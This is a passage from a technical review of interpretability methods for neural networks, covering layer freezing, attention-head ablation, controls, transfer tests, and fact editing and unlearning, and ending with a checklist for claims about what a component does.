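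The frozen random blocks also affected performance. ResNet50 did worse with them than without them. In ResNet152 on ImageNet, including them lowered the error by almost six points, so the trained layers had learned to use their output.

### Looking for memorised examples

If a network has memorised an odd training example, resetting the layer that stores it should make the network forget the example. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* to test a common belief that networks memorise such examples in their last few layers. They gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorising them.

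Researchers trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer for 50 epochs on data that included mislabelled images. They saved the weights after each epoch, then later reset one layer or group of layers at a time to its earlier weights. Accuracy on the mislabelled images stayed below 20% until epoch 30, but resetting a single layer to its state before then didn't make the finished network forget these labels. Resetting the last layers to much earlier states also did little harm. The layers that mattered most varied between the three networks.

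This test has a weakness, which is that the layers critical for the mislabelled images were also critical for the correctly labelled ones. Resetting such a layer may simply break the network. Maini and colleagues therefore added a retraining step:

1. They reset one layer to its starting weights and froze all the others.
2. They trained that layer again, using only correctly labelled images.
3. They measured how often the network still gave the wrong labels it had originally memorised.

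After one layer of a small ResNet was reset and retrained without the mislabelled images, with the other layers frozen, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels it had memorised. This happened for most layers, including the last few. The information must therefore have been in the frozen layers, which is strong evidence that the reset layer was redundant for the memorised labels.

If the labels don't come back, that doesn't prove the reset layer stored them. It may have, or the retraining may have found different weights that classify the correctly labelled images equally well but don't work with the rest of the memory in the other layers. Maini and colleagues found a clear example of the second possibility. When they retrained layer 5 of a network for handwritten digits, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% and then fell, ending below 10%. The other layers were frozen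 throughout, so they held enough information to reach the higher accuracy.

The search then moved from layers to individual neurons and channels (the image network's equivalent of neurons). Removing an average of 5.1 of them was enough to change the answer for a memorised image, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. These units were scattered over many layers, which explains why no single layer stood out.

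### Training with random attention

Researchers can also freeze a component at its random starting values and train a transformer around it from scratch. If the model learns a task anyway, that component didn't need to learn. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small models based on the Llama architecture in four versions:

- In the standard version, everything was trained.
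- In Frozen-QK, the query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ kept their random values.
- In Frozen-MLP, the MLPs kept theirs.
- In MixiT, random numbers took the place of the attention weights, so each position always received the same mixture of the earlier positions, whatever the text.

Frozen-QK can still learn where to attend. Apart from a scaling factor and the encoding of positions, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

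$$s_{ij}=x_i\,W_QW_K^{\top}\,x_j^{\top}$$

The two matrices are fixed, but training can change the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ through the embeddings and earlier layers. Suppose each vector is a single number and $W_QW_K^{\top}$ is −0.06. Position $i$ has the value 1 and attends to two other positions with the values 1 and 0. The scores are −0.06 and 0, so attention is split almost evenly, at 49% and 51%. If training changes the values to 10 for position $i$ and −10 and 0 for the other two, the scores become 6 and 0, and the first of those two gets 99.8% of the attention.

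Retrieval means finding the value paired with a given key in a list of up to 30 pairs. The multi-step task requires several retrievals in a row.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Multi-step retrieval | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding with a remainder (modulo 599) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
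| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Wikipedia text, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text, log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

The two retrieval tasks need attention that depends on the text. MixiT's accuracy of 11.2% is no better than picking one of the listed values at random, which would be right about 13% of the time. Frozen-QK learned retrieval by forming an induction head in the second layer, which relied on a previous-token head in the first, but its accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the lists grew longer. Frozen-MLP scored almost 100% on both tasks.

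Dong and colleagues describe Frozen-QK as close to the standard model on ordinary text, but they report the logarithm of perplexity, which makes the gap look smaller. If the logarithms are natural, Frozen-QK's perplexity was 34% higher than the standard model's on Wikipedia and 12% higher on the web text. MixiT's was 2.6 and 2.8 times the standard model's, respectively. So a model without trained queries and keys is moderately worse at predicting text, but one whose attention ignores the text is much worse.

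They also proved that a single layer with random, frozen queries and keys can approximate any continuous function of the preceding text as closely as one likes, on bounded inputs. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find such a solution, or how large the layer would have to be.

Memorisation called for a separate measurement. The models had to learn $512^2$ random pairs of keys and values. Each value was one of 512 numbers and so carried 9 bits, which makes about 2.36 million bits in total. Dividing the bits learned by the number of trainable parameters gives

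$$\text{bits per parameter}=\frac{9\cdot512^2\cdot\text{accuracy}}{\text{trainable parameters}}$$

| Version | Accuracy | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

Freezing the MLPs did by far the most damage. Some of this was inevitable because it halved the number of parameters that could store anything, but each remaining parameter also stored less than half as much. Freezing queries and keys removed only 8% of the trainable parameters but reduced accuracy by 31%, which suggests that trained attention helps the MLPs store or retrieve the pairs. The standard model learned every pair, so its capacity may be higher than 2.98 bits.

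A frozen random part can also fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Zhong and Andreas had earlier trained only the embeddings and the unembedding of a transformer and left every layer random. When Dong and colleagues tested this design on addition, it scored 100% with 2 layers but only 23.5% with 8. In deeper versions, the random layers made the vectors at different positions increasingly alike, destroying information the trained parts needed. MixiT, whose random mixing was designed to avoid this, still scored 100% with 16 layers.

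Dong and colleagues suggest using MixiT as a quick test of whether a task requires a model to look things up in its context. It seems well suited to that, but the results apply to the task and not to any particular trained model. MixiT can judge reviews without text-dependent attention, but a standard model may still rely on such attention to do so, and ablating it could cause heavy damage.

### Freezing lower layers against forgetting

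A model that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, investigated whether the model has really lost the old knowledge. They trained a language model from scratch on facts about 100,000 people, such as their birthdays and universities. The people were invented, so the model could not have learned about them anywhere else. They then taught it to answer questions about these people, and finally to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

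Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10% in the first 150 steps of the last stage, which lasted tens of thousands of steps. To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this after 150 steps, and to 96% when they did it at the end of the stage. The retraining couldn't have taught the model facts about people it didn't include, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, but the model had lost the ability to use it to answer questions.

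Researchers found that the weights of the lower layers moved in unusual directions during training on a new task, and tried freezing those layers along with the embeddings.

| Method | Accuracy, original people | Accuracy, new people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Lowest 8 layers frozen | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Lowest 7 layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| 20% of the old questions mixed in | 76.9% | 99.9% |
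| 50% of the old questions mixed in | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing quadrupled accuracy on the original people without any old data, but mixing in old questions worked far better. Changes in the upper layers must therefore have been enough to cause much of the forgetting.

Zheng and colleagues support the method with a calculation for a simplified model, a stack of $L$ linear layers with a running sum. If no layer's weights have a norm above $\delta$ and training changes each layer by at most $\epsilon$, the final output moves by at most about

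$$L\,\epsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\|X^0\|$$

where $X^0$ is the input. Freezing $n$ layers replaces the first $L$ with $L-n$. But this would be true of any $n$ layers, so the bound is a reason to change fewer layers and not a reason to choose the lower ones. The case for the lower layers rests on where the unusual weight changes occurred. Freezing the same number of upper layers would be a more direct test.

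The best number of frozen layers also depended on the task. The table gives average scores after the models had learned a series of tasks.

| Frozen layers | Eight mixed tasks, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Editing facts, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Learning new concepts, Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 62.5 | 36.0 |
| Lowest 1, after the first task | 47.8 | 70.9 | 37.0 |
| Lowest 2, after the first task | 48.8 | 70.7 | 42.2 |
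| Lowest 3, from the start | 53.2 | 53.8 | 33.7 |
| Lowest 6, from the start | 51.9 | 51.5 | 30.3 |

Freezing more layers helped when the new tasks resembled what the model could already do. When the tasks introduced new facts in an unfamiliar format, freezing three or six layers from the start was worse than freezing none. Zheng and colleagues think the lower layers had to learn the format first, and that this is why it worked better to freeze one or two of them only after the first task.

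### Which half to freeze in continued pre-training

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend nearly the opposite in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*. They studied continued pre-training, in which a finished model trains further on a large body of plain text, and compared three ways of training Qwen3-0.6B-Base on 262 billion tokens of Chinese. The scores are the percentage of correct answers on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, based on the probabilities the model gave to the options.

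| Layers trained | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 25.3% |
| Deeper half only | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Shallower half only | 29.6% | 28.4% |

Training the shallower half gave the best scores on both, and the pattern was similar when the model wrote its answers. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 15.72% over training the deeper half, but the absolute differences are 3 to 4 percentage points, and two of the three models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

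The comparison also uses full training as its baseline. We would need the model's scores from before this training to know whether the extra text helped at all. If the model scored well above 30% then, freezing the deeper half only limited the damage.

They chose the split based on two measurements. The first uses the same kind of intermediate predictions as Lad and colleagues to track the probability of the token that the model finally chooses. This probability changed most in the deeper layers. The second zeroes the activations at the positions of the prompt's examples, after one layer at a time, and records how much the output changes. The effect varied more sharply between adjacent shallow layers than between adjacent deep ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers carry out the task and need protection, while the shallower ones are better suited to learning.

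Neither measurement involves any training, so the two can't establish this on their own. The second also records relative change, so an effect growing from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one growing from 0.3 to 0.6. The scores from the three training runs are better evidence, but they come from one small model and one division into halves.

The advice from 2025 and 2026 needn't conflict, because Zheng and colleagues measured whether a model could still answer old questions after learning new ones, while Wu and colleagues measured exam scores after training on plain text. In the BERT experiments, training a few upper layers was enough for a single new task. The best layers to train seem to depend on what the model must learn and retain, and none of these studies supports a rule for all cases.

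Patching does not reliably show which layers to freeze. For factual knowledge, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layer causal tracing identifies isn't the best one to edit. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch for refusal of harmful requests. In six open models, freezing the layers where patching could restore lost refusal did not reliably preserve it.

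## What an intervention proves about a component's role

Researchers often reason that if removing an attention head damages a behaviour, the head performs the function behind that behaviour. The conclusion depends on several premises:

1. The intervention removed that head and nothing else.
2. The measure could register damage.
3. Removing comparable heads does less damage, including on prompts that played no part in choosing the head.
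4. The damage is greater on this behaviour than on others.
5. The head's output carries the computation itself, and not just something the computation needs.

A researcher who wants to change the behaviour usually adds a sixth premise, that the best place to change it is where the intervention located it. Each of these premises has failed in at least one experiment.

### Removing the right head

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested the first four premises on GPT-2 small. Each prompt in the main task lists four common words and then repeats the first three, as in "river chair music apple. river chair music". The model should continue with "apple". Simple addition served as a comparison task.

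The audit mentioned at the start of this report comes from the same work. It found code that zeroed a slice after the output projection. Suppose head A writes $(1,1)$ to the residual stream and head B writes $(2,-1)$, so their sum is $(3,0)$. Removing A should leave $(2,-1)$. Code that zeroes the first number of the sum leaves $(0,0)$, because it deletes the first number of each head's output and keeps the second.

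Huang ablated each of the 144 heads with both methods and measured how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The two sets of results correlated at only 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap. The faulty ranking was therefore almost useless for judging individual heads.

A short test before the experiment can catch this error. It should confirm that the intervention zeroes the chosen head's slice of the projection's input and changes nothing else in that input, and that the model's output returns exactly to normal when the intervention is switched off.

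### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small solved none of the 200 addition problems, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. If accuracy were the measure, any head whose ablation damaged copying would have appeared to have no effect on addition, which could be mistaken for evidence that the head's role was specific to copying.

The model was right 99.5% of the time on the copying task. Accuracy this close to the ceiling can still show severe damage, but it misses a loss of confidence that leaves the right word ranked first. A ceiling on the main task therefore makes damage look less specific to that task than it is. Damage looks more specific than it is when accuracy on the comparison task is near the floor and has little room to fall.

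Log-probability could fall on both tasks. It averaged −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for addition, or typical probabilities of about 44% and 0.06% for the right answer. But a continuous measure can still mislead when a model can't add, because a change in the tiny probability of the right sum may reflect a change in the probability the model gives to numbers in general, rather than damage to arithmetic.

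### Matched controls on new prompts

A researcher who tests 144 heads and reports the five with the largest measured effects has selected partly for noise. If no head mattered and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats (the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms), the five largest measured effects would still average about 0.11 nats. The same heads would average about zero on new prompts.

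To avoid this, Huang chose five heads using half of the copying prompts and measured their effects on the other half. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads, plus another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. Matching by layer matters because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, and a change there can disturb every later layer. The table gives the average effect of removing one head, in nats.

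| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, damage to copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |

A loss of 0.412 nats lowers the typical probability of the right word by about a third. None of the control sets for GPT-2 small did as much damage as the selected heads. If $k$ of $B$ control sets do at least as much damage, the p-value is

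$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

which gives $1/1001\approx0.001$ here, the lowest value possible with 1,000 controls. The order of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on the two halves of the prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so noise had little influence on the selection. Both halves used the same template, however, so the result may not extend to repetition in ordinary text.

With 20 control sets, the formula can't give a value below $1/21\approx0.048$, so correcting for several hypotheses would raise even a perfect result above the usual threshold of 0.05. A single control set is even worse, as Kadir and Sonntag (2026) show in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* using Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text. They used 12 versions of the selection method to choose sets of 100 heads that attended strongly to the relevant part of an image. They then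 forced each set to attend to either the picture with the right answer or one with a wrong answer, and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer.

Single random sets from the same layers gave differences between −0.34 and +0.84, so a selected set with a difference of 0.15 could look impressive or useless depending on which random set it was compared with. None of the 12 selected sets did significantly better than its matched controls.

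Kadir and Sonntag also blocked selected sets of heads from attending to the image. For two of these sets, the damage was 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average for 250 matched random sets. The model depended on these heads much more than on random ones, but redirecting their attention was no better at changing its answer than redirecting the attention of random heads. Evidence that a model needs a component is therefore not evidence that the component can be used to steer it, or vice versa.

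### Damage to one task or to many

To measure specificity, Huang subtracted the damage to addition from the damage to copying:

$$\text{specificity}=\Delta_{\text{copying}}-\Delta_{\text{addition}}$$

The selected heads in GPT-2 small had a specificity score of 0.139 nats, which means removing one of them also lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats. Random heads averaged only 0.011 nats, but their scores varied so much that the difference wasn't significant ($p=0.078$). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, specificity fell to 0.056 nats and $p$ rose to 0.274, although the damage to copying was again well above the controls. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads scored 0.492 nats against 0.023 for random heads ($p=0.001$).

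The same procedure gave good evidence of specificity in one model but none that held up in the other. Neither model could add, so the comparison is worth repeating with a second task that both can perform.

The heads selected in GPT-2 small are also an odd group for a copying task, with three in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11. None is among the induction heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified in layers 5 and 6, although Wang (2026) found that removing the five strongest induction heads together destroyed most of the model's copying. The selection may have missed induction heads because they can replace one another, so removing one at a time does little damage. Zero ablation may also have exaggerated the importance of the early heads by removing the constant part of their output. Huang claims that the selected heads affect copying, but does not claim that they carry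 it out.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, uses a stricter measure, which subtracts the worst damage to any other task. Quirke tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 on arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, clock times and, as a control, recalling facts. For each of the 18 combinations of model and task, Quirke looked for five heads whose removal mainly harmed that task.

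In 13 combinations the damage was clearly selective, and in two more, removing the heads harmed the target task most but also had broader effects. The other three failed to show selective damage. Removing the five arithmetic heads in Mistral did about as much damage to another task (0.953 nats) as to arithmetic (0.951 nats). The arithmetic result would look like strong evidence if it were the only one measured.

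Selectivity can also depend on the measure. Head 23.12 in Qwen had a mostly selective effect on the log-probability of arithmetic answers. But when the model wrote its answers, removing this head made 9.2% of the arithmetic answers wrong and damaged another task slightly more (10.0%).

### Moving the computation into another prompt

Even if ablating a head harms only one task, that doesn't show that the head performs the task's computation. The head could supply the numbers in the question or help later layers find the question's key word. Quirke therefore tests whether a head's output can carry the computation into another prompt. The clearest case is Qwen's handling of clock-time questions such as "What time is it 2 hours after 5:00?"

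1. Necessity. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on any other task.
2. Decodability. A simple probe could tell the tasks apart from the outputs of Qwen's selected heads, with an accuracy of 77–91% depending on the task.
3. Repair. Quirke zeroed the leading head, the first head of the first layer, then put its normal output back at some token positions. Restoring it in the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage, and restoring it in the answer repaired only 0.06.
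4. Transfer. Quirke took the head's output from an addition question and inserted it into a matching subtraction question.

If the head carried the instruction to add, the insertion should make the model add when the question calls for subtraction. For example, the answer to "2 hours before 5:00" should move from 3:00 towards 7:00. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats.

The control used an output from a question that asked for the same computation as the target but differed in other ways. There was no new operation to transfer, yet the log-probability of the source question's answer rose by 1.338 nats. The effect attributable to the operation is therefore

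$$1.209-1.338=-0.129$$

The insertion also raised the scores of impossible answers. Quirke concludes that the head's output carries general information about the source prompt rather than the operation. This is plausible for a head in the first layer, whose only inputs are token embeddings. Such a head can pass on which words the prompt contains, but not the result of any earlier computation.

The other results didn't support the hypothesis either. In Llama, restoring head 8.11 in the prompt repaired about 95% of the damage to number comparisons, but transferring its output lowered the log-probability of the source answer by 0.21 nats. In Mistral, restoring head 25.12 in the prompt fully repaired the damage for dates, but transferring its output had almost no effect (0.001 nats). In Quirke's main comparison, the damage could be repaired in the prompt for eight heads or sets of heads, and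 all eight failed the transfer test.

### What a failed transfer shows

A negative result is informative only if the test would have detected a real effect, so Quirke also ran positive controls. In one, adding a function vector for the task (a vector of the kind Yin and Steinhardt studied) raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt didn't specify the task. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the success rate stayed at zero with the same vector. The transfer experiments resemble the second case, because the target question already contains the word "before" and other heads can still pass it on.

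As another positive control, Quirke trained a small transformer three times to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. All three versions learned the task perfectly. One had a compact signal for the operation, and changing it made the model perform the other operation in 94% of cases, up from 4%. The strongest random change of the same size did so in 33%. The other two versions had no strong signal of this kind, so Quirke couldn't use them to test the method.

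These controls show that the method can work in some settings, but not that it would detect an instruction carried by an attention head in a large model when the prompt asks for something else. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. The experiments are good evidence that necessity, decodability and repair don't imply transfer, but weaker evidence that the tested heads carry no instruction.

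Passing the transfer test wouldn't establish what a head does either. A head that only relays the word "after" could trigger addition in another prompt while later layers did the adding. A head that does part of a calculation could also fail the test, for instance if its output makes sense only with the numbers in the original prompt. The table shows what each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | What it supports | What could still explain it |
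|---|---|---|
| Decodability | The head's output contains the information | No later component uses it |
| Necessity | The behaviour depends on the head's output | Loss of a constant value, or general damage |
| Specificity | The behaviour depends on it more than the other tested behaviours do | The head supplies an input that this task needs |
| Repair in the same prompt | The head's output matters at those token positions | Any information from the prompt |
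| Transfer beyond matched controls | The head's output can bring about the computation in a new prompt | Other components do the calculation in response |

### Locating a fact and editing it

If patching locates a fact in a particular layer, that layer seems the obvious place to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. They measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to each layer for each fact. Then they used an editing method called ROME, which alters one MLP's down projection, to make the model give a false answer. For each edit they calculated

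$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.99 would give a score of 0.99.

The correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. Across all tested layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

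A ceiling effect makes these figures look more dramatic than they are. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer's low scores. The high scores are still evidence against the premise, because editing layer 6 worked even for facts that tracing located in quite different layers. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning one or five layers, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance.

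The relation was strongest in a version of the editing problem designed to resemble tracing. This version added noise to the subject of the prompt, as tracing does, and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did.

One reason may be that several layers can store a fact, whether or not they store it now. Similarly, either layer in the two-layer example from the section on freezing can learn the whole correction. Tracing shows where a representation carries information during a run, while editing tests where a change to the weights can override that information.

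### Later evidence on editing

Wang and Veitch (2025) later questioned, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, whether a successful edit also shows where a behaviour is located. They studied truthful answers in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had used probes to select 16 heads, then added a vector to their outputs to make the model more truthful. Editing the selected heads this way worked much better than editing random ones, which seemed to confirm that the selected heads were especially important for truthfulness. But the method calculated the vectors from the same activations as the probes, so it may have favoured the selected heads.

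Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. The selected heads largely lost their advantage, and random sets often did as well. They also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time. For five of these, editing that head alone matched the effect of fine-tuning every layer's output projection, though none of the five had stood out in the probes. When edits work equally well in many places, a successful edit in one of them is very weak evidence that the behaviour is located there.

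The results for location itself are more mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the tracing and editing results had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. This comparison tests whether the two methods have their strongest results in the same layers overall, which is an easier test than predicting editing success for each fact, as Hase and colleagues tried to do.

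Tracing a single fact may also give unstable results. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing identified layers 12, 16 and 20 for three prompts about the Eiffel Tower and Paris. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes using gradients instead of tracing to choose which layer to edit.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that another kind of localization did help. They edited facts such as which sport an athlete plays in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Training only the components that tracing had found often worked no better than training the whole model. They then used probes to find the MLP layers that add the sport to the model's representation of the athlete, by looking for where the sport rapidly became readable. Edits to those layers held up better when they asked about the facts in multiple-choice questions, and when they retrained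 the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the rest.

Testing directly whether location matters requires a model in which researchers know where the information is. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created such models by training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people. They allowed each group's details to change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, then applied existing methods for making a model forget information.

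For each method, Boglioni and colleagues calculated the probability that a random weight from the right region would score higher than a random weight from elsewhere on a measure of how the method had changed it. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method reached 0.515, where 0.5 is chance level. A method that they restricted to the right weights reached 0.915. After further training on other people's details, fewer of the deleted email addresses resurfaced with this method than with the others. But for phone and driver's licence numbers, one existing method limited resurfacing equally well.

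Knowing where a model stores information can help to erase it, at least when researchers have trained the model to store it in a particular place. This advantage may not carry over to ordinary models, where a fact may be more widely spread and nobody knows its location in advance. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that restricting changes to supposedly relevant parameters makes a model forget more effectively.

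### No damage doesn't mean no role

A harmless ablation doesn't prove that a component is useless either, because redundancy or self-repair can hide what the component does in the intact model.

Removing two components separately and then together can reveal this kind of overlap. Let $D$ be the damage from an ablation. The interaction between A and B is

$$I(A,B)=D(A\text{ and }B)-D(A)-D(B)$$

If either component is enough for the behaviour, ablating one does no damage but ablating both destroys the behaviour, so the interaction $I$ is positive. If their effects add up, $I$ is zero. If both are needed, ablating either one already destroys the behaviour, so $I$ is negative. In Wang's experiment on GPT-2 small, the interaction between the previous-token head and the 24 other heads was 57.5 percentage points of the gain from repetition.

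Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of heads grows. Quirke tested all 31 combinations of five selected heads, but a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs alone. A researcher can at least remove whole groups, as Wang did.

Removing a component may also cause no visible damage because too few prompts were tested. When an effect never appears in $n$ independent trials, the usual 95% interval for its true rate extends up to $1-0.025^{1/n}$. Quirke tried to make Qwen swap addition and subtraction inside problems such as $(a+b)\times c$ by adding a vector to the residual stream. The swap never occurred in 32 trials in each direction, so the true rate for each could still be as high as 10.9%. In one direction the vector hardly affected the output, which makes that null result particularly weak.

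The choice of prompts also limits the conclusion. A head that helps only with French text won't matter on English prompts. The evidence usually shows at most that a head isn't needed for the prompts tested under the ablation used.

### A checklist for claims about a component

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the code changes only the chosen component | Removing parts of other components, as when code zeroes a slice after the output projection |
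| Repeat the ablation with another replacement value | Mistaking the loss of a constant, or an unfamiliar internal state, for the loss of information about the prompt |
| Check the intact model's score, and use a continuous measure | Missing damage at a floor or ceiling, or seeing specificity that comes from a floor |
| Choose components on one set of prompts and test them on another | Selecting noise |
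| Compare with many random sets of equal size from the same layers | Crediting a component with damage that similar ones would also do |
| Measure other tasks that the model can perform | Mistaking general damage for a specific role |
| Restore the component separately in the prompt and in the answer | Confusing help with processing the question and help with producing the answer |
| Transfer its output to another prompt, with same-computation and same-answer controls | Mistaking general context or a familiar answer for a computation |
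| Run the test where the effect is known to exist | Treating a test that couldn't detect the effect as evidence of its absence |
| Remove likely substitutes together | Mistaking redundancy for uselessness |
| Report a confidence interval for a null result | Treating too few trials as proof of no effect |
| Try equally well-optimised edits at random locations | Assuming that a behaviour resides wherever an edit can change it |
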